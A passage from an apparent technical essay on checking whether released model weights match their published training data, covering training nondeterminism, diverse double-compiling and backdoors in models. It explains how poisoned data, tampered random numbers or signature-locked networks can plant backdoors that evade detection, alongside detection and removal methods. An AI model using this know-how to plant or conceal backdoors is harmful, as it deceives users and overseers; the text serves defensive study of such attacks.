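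The researchers chose the insecure code deliberately, but the examples contained no opinions about humans or AI. One person could read all 6,000 in a few weeks. A careful reviewer would object to the security holes but would have had little reason to predict the other effects of training on them.

In the same study, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples didn't develop the harmful views. The code was equally bad in both data sets, so the difference came from the apparent reason for writing it. Programmers can also be surprised by what their code does, but they can trace the result back through the program step by step. The researchers had to train a model on each data set to find out what effect it would have.

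No record of provenance would help here, because repeating the run exactly would only reproduce the fault. The same is true of Wiedemann's program that prints "2+2=5", but anyone who reads that program can see the error. Reviewers may also miss traits that come from data written by other models.

The conclusion therefore holds for large models and partly for small ones. A match between weights and training data is weaker evidence of safety than a match between a binary and its source. Thompson's backdoor depended on a difference between the source code people read and the binary they ran. An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need such a difference, because the poison can go unnoticed in the published data.

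### What a verified data set is still good for

Correspondence can still be useful for models. Replying to this kind of pessimism in a later message to the Debian list, Allbery argued that finding a backdoor in source code is never easy either, and that having the training data at least makes it possible to find one in a model. Allbery expects people to build tools to search the data, quite possibly with machine learning. Without the data, they have to reverse-engineer the weights, which Allbery considers far harder. If they find the bad examples, they can remove them and, at least for a smaller model, retrain it.

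The defender also has an advantage in timing. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Similarly, Wheeler's defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack. A poisoned document that passes every filter in 2026 is still in the data set in 2030, when the filters may be better.

Suppose that, two years after a model's release, a user finds that a strange phrase makes it write insecure code. Even if nobody has read the training data, investigators can search it for the phrase, trace the documents that contain it to their source website, and check whether other developers used the same site.

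But a dishonest developer could delete the poisoned documents before publishing the data, and the investigators' search would find nothing. This trick fails if somebody has shown that the published data produce the released weights, because the cleaned data would have produced a different model. An audit of the data is therefore evidence about the model only if that correspondence has been shown.

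A match also narrows down where an attacker could have acted. It rules out an intruder who altered the weights after training, or who slipped extra documents into the run and left them out of the published set, as the SolarWinds malware did with a source file. The attacker could still have tampered with the published data, the training program, or a tool in the training stack that both the original developer and the checkers used. Malka's comparison of the two versions of xz would similarly have forced the attacker to hide the backdoor in the public source. Training data gives an attacker much more room to hide than source code does, but the evidence remains for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the data.

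## Why the same training run gives different weights

To confirm that published data produced a released model, a checker has to repeat the training run and get the same weights. With ordinary training software, the weights come out different. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the recipe of a released language model with about a billion weights and used it to train the model again from the same random seed. The new run started from the same weights as the original and read the data in the same order. Its final weights were still 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

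The chips and software libraries used to repeat the training run differed slightly from the original developer's, but runs on a single machine also diverged. Variation that remains when the inputs and the random seed are the same is called nondeterminism. Developers can remove most of it, but only before the original run, and removing it slows training.

### What the random seed fixes

In microgpt, the random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the names. Other programs also use random numbers to flip or crop training pictures, or for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Using the same seed repeats these choices too.

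This works only if the generator is also the same. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same random seed. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which most training runs. Even on one Nvidia GPU, the numbers depend on how the program divides its work among thousands of parallel lanes. The solution is a generator that calculates the thousandth number directly from the seed and the number 1,000, so the result is the same on any lane or chip.

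Setting a random seed has no effect on nondeterminism in the low-level operations used in training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, give the example of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations. Developers can't control this variation with a seed. They can only switch it off, which at the time made the library about 15 percent slower.

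### Why the order of a sum matters

Most nondeterminism comes from rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, it can represent only multiples of 8. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1:

> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
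>
> 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact result in the brackets is −99,999,999. This isn't a multiple of 8, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. The computer follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic in both cases.

Much modern training uses 16-bit numbers, which are coarser still. In the common bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 = 256. The differences are usually much smaller than in these examples. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, a single operation's output varied by 0.003 percent. But a network's computation consists largely of long sums, and the gradient is a sum over many training examples.

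The developer has to control the order in which the program adds floating-point numbers, because a different order can change the total. Sorting the results of parallel tasks, the usual remedy in ordinary software builds, doesn't help after the program has already added the numbers.

### Where the order changes

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, traces nondeterminism in training mainly to the backward pass, the part of each step that calculates the gradient. Many parts of a GPU work on the same sum, and each adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which part finishes first. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, have a similar problem. When several chips return results to the same place, the order of arrival can determine each result's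 position there.

Batch size, the number of texts a GPU processes together, also matters. Many kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the GPU, split their sums differently for small and large batches. According to Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that varying batch size is the main reason a model can answer the same question differently even if it always picks the most likely next token. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel additions finishing in varying order. Batch size varies because a server's load keeps changing.

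In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, the developer chooses the batch size and can reuse it when repeating the run. Batch size is harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model trains on its own output, so one changed token can affect everything that follows.

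The number of chips can also change the sums. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes several ways of dividing a model among chips. If each chip gets whole layers, the sums inside a layer don't change. If several chips share a layer, each calculates part of a sum, and the system then adds the parts together. With two parts the order doesn't matter, since *a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*, but four parts can be grouped in different ways, which can change the result.

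Developers often have good reasons to rearrange the work. Chang and colleagues changed how eight GPUs divided the stored numbers during one stage of fine-tuning, and that stage ran 3.1 times faster. The new arrangement used the same kinds of arithmetic but added numbers in a different order and different groups. Few people would consider this a change to the training recipe.

Different types of chip can give different results even if the order is the same. Many chips can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in a single operation that rounds once, or multiply first and then add, which rounds twice. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and has to calculate 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. It gets 0.01 if it rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds 1.21 to 1.2. The compiler usually chooses between the two methods, so a new compiler or library version can change the result on the same chip. Chips also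 differ in how they treat numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

Failures can also interrupt long runs. Donaghy and colleagues' run took 29.5 days, including almost two days for repairs and other engineering problems. After a failure, the developer restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. Besides the weights, the checkpoint has to record the program's exact position in the data, the state of its random number generator, and any running averages used to update the weights. Adam, the update rule in microgpt and many larger programs, keeps such averages of past gradients, so two runs with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps. If the run resumes on fewer machines, an ordinary program will process the data in a different order. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by putting all the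 data into one numbered sequence that didn't depend on the number of machines.

In reinforcement learning, timing can also change the final weights. In the asynchronous version, some machines generate answers while others update the weights, so each machine's speed affects which version of the weights generates a particular answer. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes how to make runs repeatable in verl, an open reinforcement learning program. The method works when the model writes a single response to each task, but not when it uses outside tools over several turns, because the tools' response times and the order in which the model's requests arrive vary between runs.

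### How small differences grow

When Wheeler compared two builds of tcc, a difference in two bytes of padding did not spread to the rest of the program. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in one weight soon affects the others.

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen trained a small image-recognition network twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, one network got 41 percent of test images right and the other 31 percent. Both ended near 90 percent, but with different weights.

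They then repeated the experiment many times and compared the finished networks. Two networks that started from different random weights disagreed on 10.7 percent of test images. Two that differed only because of cuDNN's nondeterminism disagreed on 10.5 percent, and changing a single bit caused roughly as much variation. Removing most of the nondeterminism therefore achieves very little, because a tiny difference has nearly the same effect as a large one.

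Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether this sensitivity comes from continual noise during training or from training itself. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with all other variation removed. Early in training, changing even a single weight sent the copies to different solutions, and a network with the average of their weights performed worse than either. The sensitivity fell quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were far more stable. Wider networks and a gentler start to training also reduced the sensitivity, but no setting they tried removed it from early training.

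Summers and Dinneen had found a much slower decline. Their networks varied almost as much when the nondeterminism began after 50 of 500 passes as when it was present from the start. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made only one change, while Summers and Dinneen let new differences enter at every step once the nondeterminism began. An ordinary training run is more like Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

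Chang and colleagues measured the same process in language models with a billion weights. They started three runs from identical weights, two of them on the same machine. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by about 2.5 parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2 percent, more than 7,000 times as large. The difference was almost the same whether or not the runs shared a machine. The logged loss, printed to four digits, matched for at least the first six steps, so matching loss curves don't prove that two runs have the same weights.

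The growth has to slow down eventually. In a space with a billion dimensions, two unrelated weight vectors of equal length are almost at right angles, so the distance between them is about √2, or 1.41, times their length. Runs with different random seeds ended 1.42 apart on this scale. The full rerun ended 1.34 from the original after 69,369 steps, and most of this gap had opened by step 2,500.

Models with different weights can still perform about equally well. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with 77 million weights. At step 2,000 they copied the model, perturbed the copy's weights by 0.00001, and trained both versions on the same data for 200 more steps. The loss was nearly the same, but the two models disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7 percent of the time. In a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28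 of 200 answers changed, but the score stayed at 56 percent because the gains and losses cancelled out.

The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the 200 answers. The sensitive period came at a different point for each of three random seeds, so a checker couldn't assume it had ended by a certain step. A model with 1.5 billion weights showed a similar pattern but was less sensitive, and about 2.3 percent of its predictions changed on average. Liu and colleagues also reduced the growth by damping the updates during sensitive periods. This cut the small model's disagreement to 0.83 percent but made its loss 0.11 worse. Damping also leaves the weights close but not identical, so their hashes would still differ.

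An honest rerun can fail even a test that only requires similar performance. Before attempting the larger model, Chang and colleagues retrained one with 150 million weights and expected its perplexity to stay within 1 percent of the original's on 11 sets of text, but the largest difference was 4.7 percent. A second run on their own machines differed from the first by at least as much, so the cause was probably ordinary nondeterminism.

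### Making two runs identical

Because small differences grow, a developer who wants repeatable weights has to remove all of them. The basic method is to do every sum in a fixed order. In DeepSeek's version of the backward pass, each part of the GPU keeps its own subtotal, and the program adds the subtotals in the same order every time. This uses more memory, and some parts of the chip may have to wait for others. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training can process up to 37.9 percent less data in the same time. The paper recovers some of the lost speed by rescheduling the work, which makes one of the slowest operations up to 1.28 times faster.

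Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem of batch size by splitting the calculation for each text in the same way, whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two texts of 6,000 tokens each. The kernel divides each text into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. The GPU takes in up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so an ordinary program would fill the space left after the first text with the first 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting its second piece in two. Where the cut falls depends on the length of the first text. SGLang, the program that LMSYS develops for running language models, instead leaves part of the space empty and saves the whole second piece for the next round.

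*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, gave the same answer 1,000 times in a row when run with Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels. The slowdown was 61.5 percent, which LMSYS reduced to about 34 percent within weeks. *Detent* (2026) describes a system that runs at close to normal speed. These figures are for generating text, which is only part of the work in reinforcement learning.

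The order of addition can also be fixed across several GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that adds the parts of a sum in the same pattern however many GPUs share the work, so the developer can change the number of GPUs without changing the result.

Getting the same bits from different types of chip is harder, because it requires a library whose operations round the same way on every chip. RepOps, from the company Gensyn, does this by giving up features that some chips lack. For example, it makes Nvidia GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero because Apple's do. *Verde* (2025) described an early version that worked on one GPU at a time and could make a program take four times as long to run. By 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn had used RepOps to pretrain a language model, OPEN-1B,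 on 48 GPUs.

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. In a comparison on the same six machines, ordinary software processed data 5.2 times as fast as RepOps. The actual run also hashed the full state of the model at every step, which widened the gap to about 6.7 times. The developers had switched to 8-bit whole numbers for much of the arithmetic because the 16-bit version of RepOps was 12 times slower than ordinary software on a single machine. They say the slowdown is one reason they trained on far less data than developers of similar models, and OPEN-1B does worse than those models on standard tests.

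DeepSeek's method causes much less slowdown. The company uses deterministic, batch-invariant kernels in pretraining, later training and everyday use, and reports "minimal performance overhead". These kernels make a computation repeatable on DeepSeek's own system, which is a weaker property than OPEN-1B's agreement across chips from different makers.

Several groups have made parts of reinforcement learning bit-exact. Some of this work is meant to make two runs match. Other work, including Jiang and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, is meant to make the program that generates answers calculate the same probabilities as the program that trains on them, because differences between the two can make training unstable. Matching these probabilities removes one source of variation but doesn't by itself make two runs identical.

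| Project | Scale | What matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining, 1.61 billion weights, 48 H100 GPUs | Every training step, on several types of chip | 5.2 times slower, without hashing |
| LMSYS | Reinforcement learning, 8 billion weights | The training curves of two runs | Generating text takes about 34 percent longer |
| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with single responses | The reward curves of two runs | 10 to 30 percent less throughput, more if a second model scores the answers |
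| vLLM | Reinforcement learning, 1.7 billion weights, one machine | Probabilities in the two programs | 2.4 times slower |
| Jiang | Reinforcement learning, 35 billion weights, eight H100 GPUs | Probabilities in the two programs, for the operations covered | 25 percent longer |

Developers also have their own reasons to want deterministic training. DeepSeek uses it to find faulty hardware and investigate sudden jumps in the loss, and *DASH* describes it as increasingly standard in industry. If large developers adopt it for debugging, outside checkers might benefit without having to persuade them to adopt it.

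### Which obstacles remain

The problem is partly inherent, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition and training makes small differences grow. A developer can still repeat a run exactly, as OPEN-1B demonstrates, but a full rerun with even slight nondeterminism will probably end far from the original weights. Comparing the two sets of weights then can't distinguish an honest run from one with a few extra documents in its data.

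Reinforcement learning with outside tools has a further inherent limit, because nobody can ensure that a website will return the same page, or respond in exactly the same time, a year later. A developer could instead record the tools' responses, the model's answers and the order in which training used them. A checker could then use the record as data and repeat the updates exactly, but would still need other evidence that the record was genuine.

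The remaining nondeterminism is an engineering choice. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls bit-exactness a "tractable engineering problem", and results since 2025 support this. The extra computing time depends on what kind of repetition the checker needs. Repeating a run on the same type of chip with the same libraries requires only what Wheeler calls determinism, and typically adds tens of percent or less. Getting the same weights from a different type of chip requires something like his portability, and so far takes about five times as much computing time.

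Repeating the run on the same libraries and chips is cheaper but gives weaker evidence, because a backdoor in them can affect both runs, just as a corrupted compiler can affect every rebuilder who uses it. The developer has to choose an option before training begins, because nobody can reproduce the order of additions in a finished run unless the developer fixed or recorded it.

The last obstacle is the amount of computation. Chang and colleagues' rerun, with about a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, took four days on eight H200 GPUs, or about 745 GPU-hours. Computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 10,000 times as much. That would keep 1,000 of these GPUs busy for roughly 310 days, or more than four years at OPEN-1B's slowdown. Better kernels could bring the time back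 towards 310 days, but a checker without that much computing power will be able to repeat only part of the run.

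## Would a second, independent training expose a backdoor?

If a checker retrains the whole model with the same software, a backdoor in that software will affect both runs. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) avoids this problem by using an independent compiler. A checker could apply this idea either to test the training stack itself or to produce a second set of weights and compare it with the first.

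### Testing the training stack

A training stack, apart from its chips, is ordinary software, so DDC works on it unchanged. Starting with an independent compiler, the checker rebuilds the training program, its libraries and their compilers from source, then compares the results with the originals bit for bit. This would catch a compiler like Thompson's that recognised a training program and added code to it, for instance to slip poisoned examples into the data.

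The check has to cover more software than the compilers, because Malka and colleagues showed that a tool that only handles finished programs can keep a backdoor going by itself. Outsiders also can't rebuild a component without its source, and Nvidia has long distributed the core of its cuDNN library only as a binary. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that assurance has to extend from the source through the compiler to the running program and the hardware. It notes that a compromised chip can produce backdoored behaviour without changing the weights. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that backdoors can also enter after training, when another compiler prepares the finished model for use.

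A match would show that the stack corresponds to its source, but the source could still contain a backdoor. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) applies Thompson's attack to models that write code and proposes checking several models against each other. A compromised model might add a security hole only when it sees a particular copyright notice. If such a model wrote part of a training stack, the hole would be in the source, and DDC would still report a match.

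A match also would not reveal anything about the training data or show that the developer used this stack. A developer could publish a sound stack and train the model on a different one.

### Comparing the weights

To test the weights themselves, the checker can treat the training stack as the parent compiler and the weights as its output:

> stage1 = the training stack's source, compiled with an independent compiler
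>
> stage2 = the weights that stage1 produces from the published data and random seed

If stage2 is identical to the released weights, those weights correspond to the published data and training program. The table compares the assumptions behind this test with those of DDC.

| Assumption in DDC | Equivalent for weights | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted compiler translates the parent's source correctly | The independent compiler translates the training stack correctly | Probably, where the source is available |
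| The checker's files, machines and comparison are trustworthy | The same, with enough chips to repeat the run | Mostly for small models |
| The parent's source describes a correct compiler | The stack's source describes the intended training | Reviewers can read the source |
| The compiler under test came from the stated source and parent | The weights came from the stated data, random seed and stack | The developer says so |
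| The parent corresponds to its source | The original stack corresponds to its source | The checker can test this separately |
| The parent's source is deterministic and portable | Every correct compiler produces a stack that gives the same weights | Usually not |

The method normally fails because training code isn't portable. Two correct compilers can produce programs that round differently, and training magnifies the difference. Wheeler's central proof doesn't need portability, so a match would still be conclusive. But an honest developer would almost never get a match, so a mismatch is no evidence of a backdoor.

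Training on a separately written stack would make things worse. The trusted compiler's own output (78 in the toy example) differs from the compiler under test for innocent reasons, so DDC uses a second compilation to remove that difference before making the comparison. Weights from a separately written stack would also differ for innocent reasons, but no second step would remove the difference, because no written specification requires two correctly trained models to give identical answers.

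A library such as RepOps, from *Verde*, would solve the portability problem. A checker could compile it with two independent compilers, run the training on chips from different makers, and expect identical weights. The method would then work much as it does for compilers, though training would be much slower.

### Comparing short stretches of training

A checker can also allow small differences between models and measure them. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays cloud companies to train a model and suspects some are dishonest. The client divides the training run into short stretches and has several companies repeat some of these stretches from the same starting weights. Honest companies should return similar models. A company that is also teaching the model a backdoor has to change the weights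 in other ways, so its model should stand out.

In one test, half of the companies were malicious and each inserted its own backdoor. The method identified 99.6 percent of them. It also worked with as few as three companies and against attackers who understood the method.

Short stretches help because rounding differences have little time to grow. The method also depends on some of the companies being honest, and on the malicious ones not colluding or using identical backdoors. The client supplies the data, so if the data are poisoned, every honest company will train the same backdoor into its model and the results will agree. The experiments covered image and language tasks with known correct answers. They did not include training a large language model from scratch.

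### A backdoor locked with a signature

If the checker can't usefully compare two complete sets of weights, they might compare what the models do, for example by giving both the same million inputs and investigating any difference in their answers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can fail completely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

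In the paper's first, simple version, the company divides the numbers in an application into, say, 40 groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The backdoor opens if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches its assignment. An ordinary application has about a 1 in a trillion chance (1 in 2⁴⁰) of matching. The company can make any application match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who finds the pattern of assignments in the model can use the backdoor too.

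A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker. The company puts its public key into the model, along with a small network that checks signatures. If part of an application is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives whatever answer is specified in the application. Otherwise it works normally. Someone who finds the public key still can't open the backdoor, because making a valid signature requires the company's private key. Even a collection of applications that opened the backdoor wouldn't help anyone create another such application.

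"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Imagine a tester, *A*, that receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and outputs 1 if it thinks the model is backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

> | Pr[*A*(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest) = 1] | is negligible.

A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the signature. A difference is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. In practice, the tester does no better than guessing.

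The definition has two main versions, a weaker one for black-box testers and a stronger one for white-box testers. A black-box tester can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs, while a white-box tester can also see all the weights. The signature backdoor is undetectable to black-box testers if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most cryptography also assumes. A white-box tester may be able to spot the network that checks signatures.

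A checker who has both the original honest model and the backdoored one can find the extra network immediately by comparing their weights. Comparing their answers won't expose it, because no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ, even if it can read the backdoored model's weights. A checker who has to retrain the model is in a worse position, because the new model will disagree with the suspect model on many ordinary inputs for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

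### Tampering only with the random numbers

A second construction in the 2022 paper is undetectable even to white-box testers. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which the trainer fills with random numbers and never changes. Each unit in the layer, or feature, computes a cosine from the input, and training sets only the weight of each cosine in the final sum. The model approves the loan if the sum is positive.

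The attacker follows the training program exactly and uses the right data, but draws the random numbers from a special distribution. With these numbers, a secret change to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, plus or minus whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose the model has three features, each a cosine, with values 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 and weights 1, 2 and 3. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the model approves. After the secret change, every feature has the opposite sign, the sum is −0.5, and the model refuses.

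A tester could notice that the random numbers are special only by solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can therefore reveal the weights, the data and the random numbers without exposing the backdoor. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature backdoor, though, because the secret change is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other application.

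An exact repetition of the run may also miss this backdoor. If the checker uses the trainer's random numbers, the new weights will match the old ones, because the old ones did come from the stated data, program and random numbers. Both models will then contain the backdoor. Exact comparison works only if the checker can be sure that the attacker didn't choose the random numbers, for instance because they came from a public source. The checker's run then produces a model without the backdoor, and its weights differ from the backdoored ones.

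This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a tester who sees one model and has to judge whether it has a backdoor. A checker who repeats the training run exactly knows the weights honest training should produce, and only has to see whether two files are identical. Comparing the models by sampling their behaviour loses this advantage.

### How much the theorems prove

The white-box construction is very different from a modern language model, in which training changes every layer. The 2022 paper calls the construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether the backdoor would survive if training later adjusted the random layer.

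Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that the lattice backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are at least as effective. Their own construction works on networks with many layers and gives its owner an advantage. The first layer again has to consist of fixed random numbers, and it has to compress the input. The later layers mustn't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs have to be whole numbers within a fixed range.

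The owner of this backdoor knows a secret way to change any input that barely affects the network's output, even though the changed input may look quite different. In a small test on pictures of clothing, the network treated an altered picture of an ankle boot as much closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot. The backdoored and honest weights follow almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited time could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently, so the trainer's advantage is mainly knowing how to produce them. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could also use this knowledge to prove who trained the model.

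Both kinds of construction depend on cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker can build the signature backdoor with essentially any secure signature scheme, so breaking some older ones wouldn't rule it out. The 2022 theorem relies on the hardness of problems about lattices in general. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, but Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure.

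The theorems also don't show that practical backdoors are undetectable. Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models come from poisoned data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that such backdoors can't have the same protection if the rule for the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples.

If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model the secret rule for recognising the trigger, then the training program is a method for learning that rule from 1,000 examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and defender both succeeded with the easier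 rule, but did no better than chance with the other, which was as hard as a lattice problem.

This is of limited help because the defender needs examples of the trigger. Those might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack, but someone checking a newly released model has none. Kaneko says that working out a trigger's rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers.

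### Recent comparisons of models

Researchers have developed many ways to compare real models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and uses a third model to summarise how their answers differ. This can reveal a general difference in behaviour, but 1,000 prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger.

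Comparing the models' internal activity could reveal more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for models with different designs by learning a shared set of features and looking for those only one model has. The method is meant to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for, which makes it useful for comparing independently trained models. However, a feature found in only one model may reflect different training data.

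*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a comparison model to match the suspect model's internal activity, then looks for any remaining gap between the two. Attempts to hide a backdoor by suppressing this gap also weakened the backdoor. However, the clearest results came from backdoors the researchers had planted themselves. The paper also warns that comparing a base model with its later assistant version can't show whether somebody added a behaviour on purpose.

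Other methods examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that flags a model if it scores higher than every clean model in a reference group. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models because the researchers had trained those two with smaller steps. After the changes were rescaled, the method no longer flagged those two and still caught the backdoored models in that test. A harmless change in the training recipe can therefore look like an attack, just as a harmless change in rounding can.

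It is hard to say which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers had usually tested their methods on their own backdoored models, so the published results weren't comparable. It tests seven methods on the same five backdoored models, all made from one 4-billion-weight model. Each test compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, so none of them involves a second, independent training. A backdoor already in the base model would be on both sides of the comparison, like the tampered copy of strip.

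*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) comes closer to the original idea by comparing a suspect model with many separately trained models, some clean and some poisoned. One experiment used 90 of each for reference and 25 of each for testing. With so many clean models, a checker can see how much clean training runs normally vary, which a single retraining can't show. This is practical for small models, but hardly for one that takes months to train.

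### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without first finding out whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gets a random 15 percent of its calculations wrong. (The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.) To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. All three calculations are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 percent. Corrupting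 the program's answer to *x* + *y* doesn't help an attacker, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

The method works because sums with different numbers are related in a known way. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as small decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except what the user can check, such as its accuracy, so the results hold even if a backdoor is undetectable. But writing essays or programs has no known structure of this kind, so the proofs don't yet help with language models.

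The 2022 paper considers two simpler remedies. The first is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which blocks a backdoor if the secret change is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change. The second is to train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. The paper shows that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one more layer but a similar size, so that the usual kind of further training has no effect on it. A user would probably notice that training did nothing, but this would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

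### Using the new model instead

A checker who has trained a second model could use it and discard the suspect model. Someone checking a compiler has a good reason to keep the suspect compiler, because the trusted one may be slow or lack features. A retrained model should be about as good as the original, so there is less reason to keep the original.

This also avoids the problem of honest differences, because nobody has to compare anything. It protects the user against a dishonest trainer who altered the weights, chose special random numbers or secretly added documents. In the 2024 paper, retraining is the standard to beat, because a method for removing backdoors is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

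Retraining replaces the check only for people who trust the new trainer. Everyone else has the same problem with the new weights as with the old ones. If the backdoor came from the published data, the new model will probably learn it too.

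## Checking a training run by repeating or proving it

A checker who can't afford to repeat a whole training run can repeat parts of it. Developers save checkpoints as they train, which divide the run into segments. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with what the developer saved. If every segment is genuine, so is the whole run. Different people can therefore check different segments, or one person can check a few at random.

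### Commit first, then check

Random checks work only if the developer doesn't know which segments the checker will repeat and can't change the records afterwards. The developer therefore publishes hashes of the data, training program, random seed and checkpoints before the checker chooses the segments. The hashes don't reveal the weights, but they stop the developer from swapping in a different checkpoint later.

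*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning that a client pays another company to do. The company hashes a record of every step, including the loss and the size of the change in the weights, and seals the complete list. The auditor draws steps at random only after the company has sealed the list. If there is a checkpoint every ten steps and the auditor draws step 47, they restore the checkpoint from step 40 and repeat seven steps.

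Suppose that *k* of *n* segments are false and the checker repeats *m* of them. The chance of catching at least one is

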